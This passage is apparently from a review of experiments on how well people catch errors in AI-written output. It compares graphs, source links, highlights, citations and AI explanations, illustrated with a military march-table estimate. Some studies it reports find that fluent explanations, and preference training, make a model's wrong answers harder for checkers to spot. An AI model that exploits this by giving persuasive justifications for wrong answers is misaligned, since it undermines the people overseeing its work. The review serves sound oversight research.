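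Judging each piece in its original context is one way to keep the benefits of splitting. *The Warrant Gap* keeps the separate pieces as a framework but scores the evidence for each against the full original claim. A simple version for staff would show the original sentence on screen beside every numbered claim. This would not help when neither the sentence nor the claim states a necessary condition. The paper has a separate label for evidence that appears to support a claim until a hidden condition defeats it. An example is a speed that applies only in daylight but that the writer never marked as a daylight speed.

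### Checks that ignore the circumstances

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks equations while a language model is still writing its solution. The program puts sample numbers into both sides of each finished equation and compares the results, which takes about 25 milliseconds. If the sides differ, it stops the model, deletes whatever followed the bad line and adds a note that the line is wrong. On 2,700 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of three freely available models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Checking without context can produce false alarms as well as missed errors.

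The program never reads the problem, so it can't detect that the model has misread the question or started from a false premise. It also skips equations that only give a value to a symbol, such as *v* = 30, so it would miss a wrong speed in the column's calculation. Depending on the model, the program found a faulty equation in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong answers.

Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that such a program can also reject an equation that is true under the problem's own assumptions. For example, an officer can correctly write that 2000 plus six hours is 0200, because the clock restarts at midnight, but a program that compares 20 + 6 with 2 will reject the equation.

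The researchers don't report how many of these false alarms there were, but their results suggest there could have been many. The largest of the three models got 38 percent of its answers wrong without help, and the same check flagged more than half of those unaided answers. So at least 15 in every 100 answers contained a flagged line but still ended correctly. In some of these, the model probably made a mistake and recovered from it, while in others the flagged line may have been correct.

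The researchers suggest training models to state the relevant assumptions so that a checker can take them into account. For the march table, that would mean recording that times are on a 24-hour clock and that the move runs past midnight, facts the staff would find too obvious to list as assumptions.

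## Experiments on whether people catch more errors

Several experiments have compared how many errors people find when a model's output comes in different formats. The participants were students and people paid to take part online, and they checked school mathematics, basketball reports, trivia and science articles. No study described below used officers or staff estimates. Some formats helped people catch more errors, and others made them miss more.

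### Steps, code and graphs

A model usually explains a calculation in a block of text, and the reader has to keep track of the numbers. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared plain text with three other displays of the same reasoning:

- a stepwise display, which shows one step at a time
- a code-like display, which has a line of simplified program code for each step and keeps the current values in view
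- a graph, which draws each number as a box and joins the boxes by the operations between them

All three keep the problem and a summary of its key numbers on the left of the screen and give each quantity its own colour.

The researchers randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of the four formats. Each student judged ten worked solutions to school word problems, with no time limit, and had to name the faulty step in any solution they rejected. The wrong solutions contained nine types of error, including faulty unit conversions, missing steps and values that didn't match the problem.

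| | Plain text | Stepwise | Code-like | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step named correctly | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Each of the three displays did significantly better than plain text on the top two rows. The differences among the three, and the differences in time, could be due to chance. The gain wasn't significant for any single type of error, so the experiment doesn't establish which errors the displays help with. The paper reports the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures. The evidence for the displays therefore comes from the separate comparisons with plain text.

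A more serious limit is that nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong. Zhou and colleagues wanted one example of every error type and thought that a balanced set of 18 solutions would tire people. But a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, which is better than any group did. With only one correct solution per student, each format received only about 30 verdicts on correct solutions, too few to show whether a format causes more false alarms.

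The scores still allow a rough estimate of the share of errors people caught. The graph group caught between 84 and 95 percent of the wrong solutions, depending on how it judged the few correct ones. The plain-text group caught between 71 and 82 percent, so the graph group caught more errors even on the least favourable assumption. The ranges for the stepwise and code-like displays overlap with the plain-text range, so this calculation can't show whether those displays helped people catch more errors.

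A graph might help an officer check the column estimate in a way that a list of formulas doesn't. If the summary on the left lists six groups in the column, but no line connects that number to the arrival time, the officer can see a reason to ask whether the estimate left out the gaps between groups.

### Links back to the source

To check a figure, a reader often has to find it in a table first. SymGen is meant to shorten that search. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested it on sports reports in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*. The model receives a table and writes a text about it, using the name of a table entry, such as `visitor.city`, wherever a value belongs. Software then replaces the name with the value, in this case "Portland". A reader who points at the word sees which entry it came from.

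In the column estimate, the model would write `last_arrival` and the software would print 2352, so the model could not copy 3:52 as 3.52. The model could still choose the wrong entry, but when three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports, they judged more than 99 percent of them correct.

Sixty online volunteers then compared basketball reports with the statistics of each game. Each volunteer checked four reports, two with links and two without. The researchers had put an error in about half the reports by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most two units. The volunteers took 1.98 minutes per report with links and 2.50 minutes without, and were equally likely to find the errors either way.

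That is a saving of about a fifth, with no sign that people caught fewer errors. The data for a game had about 640 entries on average, so most of the saving probably came from less searching. People with the links didn't seem to use them to check more thoroughly, although pointing at a false figure could reveal the error, for example by showing that a player's "points" came from the entry for shooting percentage. The experiment covered only one kind of error, a single false figure that a patient reader could find in the table without links, so it doesn't show whether links help with a wrong method or a missing fact.

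*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", tested a similar idea with a worse result. The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then adds matching tags where it uses those facts in its answer. The screen shows each fact and its uses in the same colour. Unlike in SymGen, the model writes every number itself, so colouring a figure does not make it more certain to be right.

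Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half the students saw answers with colour highlighting, and the others saw the same kind of answers without it. The pool contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62 | 47 |
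| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With highlights, students were about a quarter faster and more willing to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Three of the wrong answers they accepted show how this can happen:

- A question asked how many field goals a kicker scored in the last quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two and answered "two". The passage mentioned a third at the very end.
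- A festival costs 420, a youth club will pay a fifth of it, and the organiser has 90. The model worked out the club's share correctly but forgot to subtract it, so it gave the missing amount as 330 instead of 246.
- The model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

The column estimate could overlook a bridge, leave the gaps out of a sum, or contain an arithmetic error. Highlights show the facts that the model used, so they probably drew the students' attention away from the facts it had missed.

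The drop on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. The students' scores varied widely. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations between students, the drop is about two and a half times the difference chance would typically produce, while the gain is smaller than that difference.

The rule for timeouts may have widened the gap. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect", reasoning that someone who can't verify an answer shouldn't trust it. This raises a slow group's accuracy on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones, which is the pattern the plain-text group showed. The rule probably explains only part of the result, because the gap on wrong answers was three times the gap on right ones, but it could explain more if students ran out of time mainly on wrong answers.

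### More right verdicts, more missed errors

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the students gave 75.5 percent right verdicts on plain text and 69.7 percent with highlights. Most models are right more than half the time, however, and the comparison depends on how often. If *m* is the share of answers that are right, then

- right verdicts on plain text = 78.8 × *m* + 72.2 × (1 − *m*)
- right verdicts with highlights = 84.5 × *m* + 54.8 × (1 − *m*)

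Highlights raise the share of right verdicts by 5.7 points when the model's answer is right and lower it by 17.4 points when the answer is wrong. If *m* is the share of answers the model gets right, the two effects cancel when 5.7 × *m* = 17.4 × (1 − *m*), which gives an *m* of about 0.75. Above that, highlights raise the overall share of right verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues' models got at least 80 percent right on most of 17 sets of questions, and the same formula gave them an estimated average gain of 3.3 points over all 17.

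Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right. The students' rates would then produce this:

| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 782 | 815 |
| False alarms | 191 | 140 |
| Missed errors | 28 | 45 |

With the highlights, overall accuracy rises by more than three points, but missed errors rise by about 60 percent. There are 51 fewer false alarms and 17 more missed errors. Time aside, the highlights are worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about three times the harm of a false alarm, as in the invented comparison of prose with a new layout. They save about 4.2 hours, or a little under 15 minutes for each additional missed error, an exchange few logistics officers would accept when checking a fuel estimate for sixty trucks.

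The trade-off becomes more attractive as models improve. If 99 percent of the answers are right, highlights avoid 32 false alarms for each additional missed error, which may well be worthwhile for routine paperwork. This calculation assumes that people would check as carefully as the students did. But half the answers the students saw were wrong, and someone who encounters an error once in a hundred drafts may check less carefully.

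### Source passages and AI explanations

In an early study of supporting material, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT explanations to people who were checking claims. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool each other, and half of the claims were false. Five groups of 16 online workers judged 20 claims each. One group saw only the claim, and the others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, a ChatGPT explanation of whether the claim was true, or some combination.

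ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims. The table shows the workers' results separately for the claims ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong, including for the groups that didn't see its explanation.

| What people saw | Right verdicts where ChatGPT was right | Right verdicts where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
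| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74 percent of the time with ChatGPT's explanations and 73 percent with passages, and they took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

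Showing people both the passages and the explanation didn't solve this. They took 2.7 minutes and did no better than with passages alone, although many wrote that they had relied mainly on the passages. Showing arguments on both sides removed most of the over-reliance, but people then had to choose between two fluent paragraphs, and they did worse on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. This suggests that if a staff asked its model for the case against its own estimate, the objections would make officers more cautious but not much better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

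That study used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but the same pattern appeared in a more recent experiment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, studied people checking data that a model had extracted from three popular articles about protecting endangered animals. For each article, the model filled in five fields, such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding. This task is close to checking whether an estimate has copied the right facts from an order.

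All the model's answers turned out to be right, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too, and on average 30 percent of the answers that people saw were wrong. The researchers recruited 162 people online and divided them into three groups:

- One group could open the full article.
- One group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, which a keyword search had picked out.
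- One group saw an explanation of the answer by a language model.

The paper reports how often people gave the right verdict and how often they accepted an answer. These two figures are enough to work out the detection rate. Take 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. The explanation group accepted 86.5 of them and gave 80.8 right verdicts. Both numbers include the right answers that the group accepted. The first also includes every error it missed, and the second every error it caught. The group therefore missed 5.7 more errors than it caught, which means about 18 missed and 12 caught. The same steps give the last two rows for all three groups:

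| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Right verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

People given explanations caught a much smaller share of the errors, and this drop is statistically significant, although the differences in right verdicts are not. They accepted nearly every answer. If 90 percent of the answers had been right, the same behaviour would have given the explanation group the highest share of right verdicts, at 92 percent, against 89 percent for the full article and 84 percent for passages. But that group would also have missed 60 errors in every 1,000 answers, compared with 26 for the full article and 19 for passages.

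The design of the explanations accounts for some of this. The researchers told the model to justify the answer, but participants read that a different AI would check it. The model sometimes objected, but it mostly defended the answer it was given. The experiment is therefore a good test of an estimate presented with arguments in its favor, but a weaker test of an independent second opinion.

For short answers such as a location, people were about equally accurate with all three kinds of support. For lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article. People with passages rejected more of these answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain all the evidence. This suggests linking "the column has 120 vehicles" to one line of the vehicle return, but giving the checker the whole file for a claim that the route has no restrictions, because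 that claim summarizes all of it.

The volunteers had no stake in the data, and professional curators might have been harder to persuade. Irons and colleagues also dropped results where people had barely opened the supporting material, so their figures don't cover officers who approve a draft without opening the evidence.

### Measuring whether a justification helps

These studies test particular formats, but Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a general score for whether the reasoning a model shows with its answer helps someone judge that answer. They needed a score that a checker can't raise by accepting every answer.

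Their method asks for two judgements of each answer, one without the justification and one with it. It then sorts the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the judgement without the justification was right. The score is the average, over the four groups, of the share of right verdicts with the justification:

score = ¼ × (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

A perfect checker scores 1. A checker who accepts everything gets 0 in the two groups of wrong answers and 1 in the two groups of right ones, so their overall score is 0.5, the same as guessing.

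Zhu, Truong and colleagues used the score to follow a small open model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. In supervised training, the model learns from example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer that judges chose over an alternative. On school word problems, the results were:

| | After supervised training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are right | 65.9% | 82.2% |
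| *a*: wrong answers that had looked right, now caught | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| *b*: wrong answers that had looked wrong, still caught | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| *c*: right answers that had looked wrong, now accepted | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| *d*: right answers that had looked right, still accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Score | 0.854 | 0.823 |

Preference training made the model much more accurate but also made its wrong answers harder to spot. The researchers think the training makes every answer more fluent, which removes signs that something is wrong. Another explanation is that the model stopped making its obvious mistakes, leaving only the difficult ones. The effect was smaller on competition mathematics, and on one set of general-knowledge questions the first row of errors improved slightly.

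The most accurate models in the comparison tended to have the lowest scores. On the word problems, raters caught very few of the wrong answers from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. But each set had only 200 questions, and a model that gets 98 percent right leaves about four wrong answers to judge, so the general trend is more convincing than any single figure.

Three small language models made nearly all these judgements. To see whether models can stand in for people, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition problems. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with a justification. The students were right in 127 of 152 judgements (83.6 percent) without justifications and 123 of 152 (80.9 percent) with them, so the justifications made no measurable difference. The models were right only 55 percent of the time when they saw the answer alone and had no room to reason, and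 85 percent when they also saw the justification. Justifications seem to help a checker who couldn't have judged the answer unaided. An infantry officer reading a fuel estimate may gain more from a justification than a logistics officer would.

The models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. Agreement reached about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, once the researchers let the models reason about the answers that came without a justification. This supports using models to compare formats cheaply, but a small difference between two formats found with models could easily disappear or reverse with people.

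The researchers then rewrote the justifications in three ways without changing the answers. One version, which resembles a claim list, has numbered steps with one calculation, fact or deduction each, and states implicit steps. Another uses a more formal style, and the third uses fewer words. No version improved the score consistently, and all three lowered it on school word problems for every model. On competition mathematics, numbered steps made raters more suspicious in general. For one model, Llama 3.1, raters caught 69 instead of 65 percent of the wrong answers that had looked right, and 85 instead of 76 percent of those that had looked wrong. They also accepted fewer of the right answers, 70 instead of 73 percent and 87 instead of 91 percent in the corresponding groups. Rewriting the least confident answers in more hesitant language didn't help much either, because the models were often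 confident when they were wrong.

The scores rose when the rewriting added information from outside the justification. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same problem and marked the steps where they disagreed. This raised the score for every model on both sets of problems, by 0.02 to 0.08. The comparison didn't work reliably for factual questions. For those, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the justification and add a note beside any that was wrong or that it couldn't verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

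A staff could use both methods. It could ask for several independent drafts of the column's timing and show the officer where they differ, for example where one draft includes the gaps between groups and another leaves them out. This method fails when every draft contains the same mistake, as happened in the financial tests when seven agents misread one question. Notes from a second model are only as good as its verdicts, and the CSIRO experiment showed that people tend to believe a second model even when it defends an error.

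### Why the results differ

The share of wrong answers explains some of the disagreement between the studies. A format that makes people suspicious does well when most answers are wrong, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, and one that makes people trusting does well when most are right. Recalculating one study's scores with another's share of wrong answers removes this effect. If nine in ten answers in the highlighting study had been wrong, its plain-text group would have scored 73 percent, almost the same as the 73.5 percent in Zhou and colleagues' plain-text group, so the two sets of students were apparently about equally good at checking ordinary text. However, the highlighted group would have scored 58 percent, while the stepwise display, which also uses colour, scored 80.6 percent. The share of wrong answers therefore does not fully explain the difference between these two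 formats.

The rules of the two experiments may explain more of the difference in results. Students who judged highlighted answers had two minutes and only had to choose "correct" or "incorrect". Those with the stepwise display had no time limit, went through the steps one by one, and had to say which one was wrong. That requirement gives people a reason to examine each step, and a staff could easily add it to its own checking form. Nobody has yet measured its effect separately from the display's, since the plain-text group also had to name the wrong step and still did worse.

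The studies also used different kinds of error. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues inserted single false figures, which anyone can find by looking in the right place. The wrong answers in the highlighting study were a model's own mistakes, and some were omissions, which leave nothing to highlight. The tests with restyled justifications used models rather than people as raters. Numbered steps and shorter sentences save a tired person effort, but a language model can read dense text without difficulty, so a layout could help people without helping model raters.

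The table compares the time each format saved with its effect on error detection. For ChatGPT's explanations, detection means reaching the right verdict on claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly.

| Format and comparison | Study | Time saved | Change in errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph instead of plain text | Zhou and colleagues | 11%, not significant | 2 to 25 points more |
| Links to table entries instead of none | Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | 21% | No difference |
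| Highlights instead of plain text | Nguyen and colleagues | 24% | 17 points fewer |
| Passages instead of full article | Irons and colleagues | 28% | 7 points more |
| AI explanation instead of full article | Irons and colleagues | 45% | 33 points fewer |
| AI explanation instead of passages | Si and colleagues | 60% | 19 points fewer |

Saving time doesn't in itself make people miss more errors. Links and passages saved about as much time as highlights did, and people caught as many errors as before or slightly more. Irons and colleagues explain their own result with a distinction from research on automation. Software that gathers information for people, as a link to a source does, usually helps them. People are less likely to notice when software is wrong if it also recommends a decision, as a paragraph defending the column's speed does.

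Highlights fall between the two, since they point to facts but the model chooses which facts matter. The same is true of an assumption register written by a model, and none of these experiments measured whether people reading one would still think of the lights.

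## Experiments on whether people trust the output more

Splitting a model's answer into facts and checking each one can make people much more willing to trust it. Vladika and colleagues tried this method, called atomic fact-checking, on questions about cancer guidelines. Adams and colleagues then tested it in a randomised trial in cancer care, reported in May 2026. In the trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings, and the share expressing trust rose from 26.9 to 66.5 percent.

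Those two percentages don't show how much of the new trust was justified. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong. Clinicians would express trust about 66.5 percent of the time if they trusted 74 percent of the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones, or if they trusted 63 percent of the right ones and all of the wrong ones. Telling these cases apart requires a separate figure for the wrong recommendations. The difference matters because Vladika and colleagues' software marked about half of the false facts in new material as true. If a trial's software did the same, clinicians would see some wrong recommendations with a favourable verdict attached.

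### Source links in a more accurate tool

In *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot they had built for urologists. UroBot looks up reference documents before it answers and shows a reference and a preview of the source text with each response. Thirty urologists judged both tools on ten cancer cases. They rated 73 percent of UroBot's recommendations correct and 50 percent of ChatGPT's. For verifiable sources, they gave UroBot 84 percent and ChatGPT 35 percent. They also preferred UroBot when asked which tool they trusted. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28 percent were outdated or did not exist.

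Trusting a more accurate tool more is right, but the tools differed in both accuracy and links, so the trial can't show which difference led the urologists to prefer UroBot. The same urologists also judged whether the recommendations were correct, and seeing a reference to a guideline page may have influenced those judgements too. They rated about a quarter of UroBot's recommendations as not correct, but their general preference for UroBot doesn't show whether they trusted those recommendations less than the others.

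### Citations that few people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, kept the model the same and changed only the citations. They recruited 303 people online and had each of them ask a website ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, the website cut them to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the links were the top results of a web search on the answer. For the rest, the website picked links at random from those it had found for earlier participants' questions.

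Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links give no evidence for an answer, so the trust they added was unjustified.

Few people would have noticed that the random links were irrelevant, because people checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10 percent. To check a citation, they only had to hold the mouse over its number to see the web address, so even these people may not have read the source. The answers they checked received lower ratings. Seeing an irrelevant address may have led people to lower their ratings, but people may also check mainly the answers they already doubt, as Ding and colleagues had expected. Checked answers with random links had an average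 rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

The researchers did not test whether the answers were right. Their results are still relevant to claim lists, because an officer can glance at a link such as "Vehicle return, 1600 today" and accept it without opening the return.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did control which answers were right. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. They had help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave either a bare answer or an answer with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers chose questions that fewer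 than half of a test group got right, so most participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

| | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

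People accepted both right and wrong answers more often when they came with explanations. The rise for wrong answers is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people reject them. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and cut acceptance of wrong ones by ten points. When a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, people accepted it almost as often as when it came with neither, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources.

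In the bottom two rows, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, yet people rated the justification for those answers higher and felt more confident in their own final choice. Some of that confidence may have been deserved, since more of them had rejected the wrong answer. A questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what people do, because ratings alone would have shown more trust and missed the fall in over-reliance.

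The links reduced acceptance of wrong answers even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. People opened a link for about 28 percent of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. If the whole drop came from those answers, acceptance of them must have fallen by about 36 points. That is plausible, as 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. The researchers also found the links real, relevant and generally accurate, which a staff can't assume about links its model has chosen.

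People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One response said "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which would mean about half live there. People still accepted 69.7 percent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt. The sixty-truck draft also contradicts itself, in its arrival time. A claim list that puts the distance, speed and times on neighbouring lines might make the contradiction easier to notice, but nobody has tested that.

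### Reading a source and believing it too readily

Opening the source does not always prevent false reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors who worked in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw a model's answer with the passages it cited and had to mark whether each passage supported the answer. They could then change their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that the doctors would judge the text and not its reputation.

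The doctors' share of right answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. There was no group without the model, so some of the gain may come from having a second look at the question. The decisions where either the doctor or the model was right, but not both, show what the passages did:

| | Doctor saw support in at least one passage | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
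| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the model's answer was wrong but the doctor thought a passage supported it, the doctor gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that are about the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. In the column estimate, the daylight table would be such a passage, and an officer who opens it may become more confident in the wrong speed.

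There were only 23 cases, and the researchers did not control the doctors' ratings. A doctor who was already wavering may have been more likely to see support in a passage, in which case the passage did not cause the change of mind. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that showing sources is a safeguard in itself.

### Whether more trust is a good result

An accurate, checkable tool doesn't help people who ignore its output. In *Physicians’ acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, doctors in gynaecological cancer care expected such tools to improve their decisions (a median rating of 6) but had only moderate trust in the recommendations (a median of 4). In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were wrong failed to take the model's right answer 61 times, while doctors who were right switched to the model's wrong answer 17 times. Too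 little trust therefore lost more than three times as many right answers as too much trust. If nearly all the recommendations in the oncology trial were sound, clinicians who trusted only 26.9 percent of them were distrusting good advice, and the rise to 66.5 percent was an improvement.

Similarly, an officer at a headquarters who distrusts every draft will work out the march table by hand late at night, make mistakes, and have less time to think about the bridge.

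The objection is that a format can make people trust an estimate without checking it. Random links had this effect in Ding and colleagues' experiment. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of studies on AI explanations, cites an experiment in which people trusted placebo explanations, which look like explanations but have no useful content, about as much as real ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), which covers 45 studies, found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in AI but may also lead them to trust its wrong recommendations. Such trust also reduces later checking, because an officer who thinks errors are rare has less reason to look for them. Errors that no layout displays, such as the missing fuel for the return journey, are then even more likely to go unnoticed.

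The count of 61 against 17 is also a weaker argument for trust in a headquarters than in a clinic. In Chanda and colleagues' study, both kinds of mistake ended in a wrong answer, but for a staff, a missed error usually does far more harm than a false alarm. More trust is useful when it goes to the right drafts, and an average over all drafts doesn't show whether it does. Higher trust scores are therefore not a reason for a staff to adopt a format.

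### What a trust study has to include

A trust study, like a detection study, needs known errors, and it has to report trust in the wrong outputs separately. Some medical trials already use planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. One group received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT. The other group received suggestions with serious deliberate errors and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite the course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three of the six cases each doctor saw contained deliberate errors, so the researchers could compare how the same doctor responded to good and bad advice.

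The people in the study should resemble those who will check the estimates. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant gain. The students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking how confident they were would not have been a reliable way to find errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which experienced doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than students did. Results from cadets may therefore not apply to officers who have run night moves for years.

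The formats must also contain the same answers, which was not the case with UroBot and ChatGPT, and some of the supporting material should be deliberately poor. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that only matches the topic, evidence that contradicts them, and no evidence. For the column, that would mean one draft with the correct speed of 16 km/h and one with an incorrect 30 km/h, both for a march without lights. Each draft would appear with a link to the rule for driving without lights, with a link to the daylight table, and with no link. If officers trust the 30 km/h draft more with the daylight table than with no link, the link is increasing their trust in a wrong answer. If the link to the rule for driving without lights makes them reject that draft, it is helping them catch the error.

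Officers should then have to approve the draft or send it back, while the software records whether they opened the source. The experiment can also collect ratings, but Kim and colleagues' results show that ratings can rise while acceptance of wrong answers falls.

These experiments need many judgements. If officers accept 40 percent of wrong drafts in one format and 50 percent in another, researchers need about 390 judgements of wrong drafts per format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They need more if each officer judges several. If one draft in ten is wrong, that means 3,900 drafts per format, or 7,800 for the two. The oncology trial collected 7,476 ratings, so a trial of that size could be nearly large enough if a tenth of its recommendations were wrong. Making half the drafts wrong would reduce the total to about 1,560,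 but so many errors would probably make officers more suspicious than usual, and the study would then underestimate how many wrong drafts they normally accept.

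## Experiments with spreadsheets and data analysis written by AI

In most of the experiments above, people judged finished text. An officer who checks a march table would also have the workbook or program, and might have watched an AI agent build it. Several research groups have studied programmers, graduate students, office workers and marketing staff in roughly that position. Most of the studies had 10 to 24 participants, so small differences between tools mean little.

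### Values along the way

One way to make AI-written code easier to check is to show the values it calculates on the way to its result. Programmers normally have to decide which values matter, add instructions to print them, run the program, and match each printed line to the code that produced it. A live display shows the values without any of that work. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) compared programmers with and without such a display as they worked with code that an AI had suggested. All six failed attempts to judge the code were in the group without the display. Some people accepted wrong code because they hadn't looked closely enough at what it did when it ran. Others, on a different task, relied on the suggestions too little because they had no easy way to test them.

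Six is a small number of failures, but if the groups were the same size and equally prone to failure, all six would land in the same group only about 3 percent of the time. The result also fits the rule that people check when checking takes little effort.

The march program shown earlier imitates a live display by giving the result after each line. If the model leaves out the gaps between groups, the line for passing time shows 12 minutes instead of 37, and an officer who has stood at a checkpoint while six groups went by may well doubt it. But if the model wrongly used a daylight speed, the speed would still look normal.

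ColDeco, a 2023 research tool, does something similar for spreadsheets. According to *Co-audit* (2023), it lets the user split a calculated column into helper columns, each described in plain language, without reading the code. In one example, a program builds a person's initials from first, middle and last names, and a helper column holds the initials of the first two. The tool also summarises the rows so that the user can quickly find those that need a closer look. In the initials example, an obvious row to check would be someone without a middle name. In the column's workbook, it might be a group whose vehicle count is blank.

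### A description in place of the calculation

Many officers will read only the model's account of what the program did. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well such readers find flaws. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, analysed 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company and answered eight requests. Each answer explained the method and the result in plain words. Virk and Liu corrected any explanation that didn't match the code, so participants read an accurate description of the flawed approach.

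A highlighted note on every task warned the ten participants that the AI often makes mistakes. The three best performers would earn a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay, and everyone had to restate the method in their own words before judging it. Even so, they caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the flaws that could lead to a bad decision.

| What was wrong with the analysis | Who noticed |
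|---|---|
| Asked about the best price between $800 and $1,200, the model tested only $1,000. | 5 of 10 |
| It explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. | A minority |
| It looked for the best advertising and pricing only within the range the company had already tried. | Nobody |
| It left out useful variables when asked to add some that would help predict sales. | Nobody |

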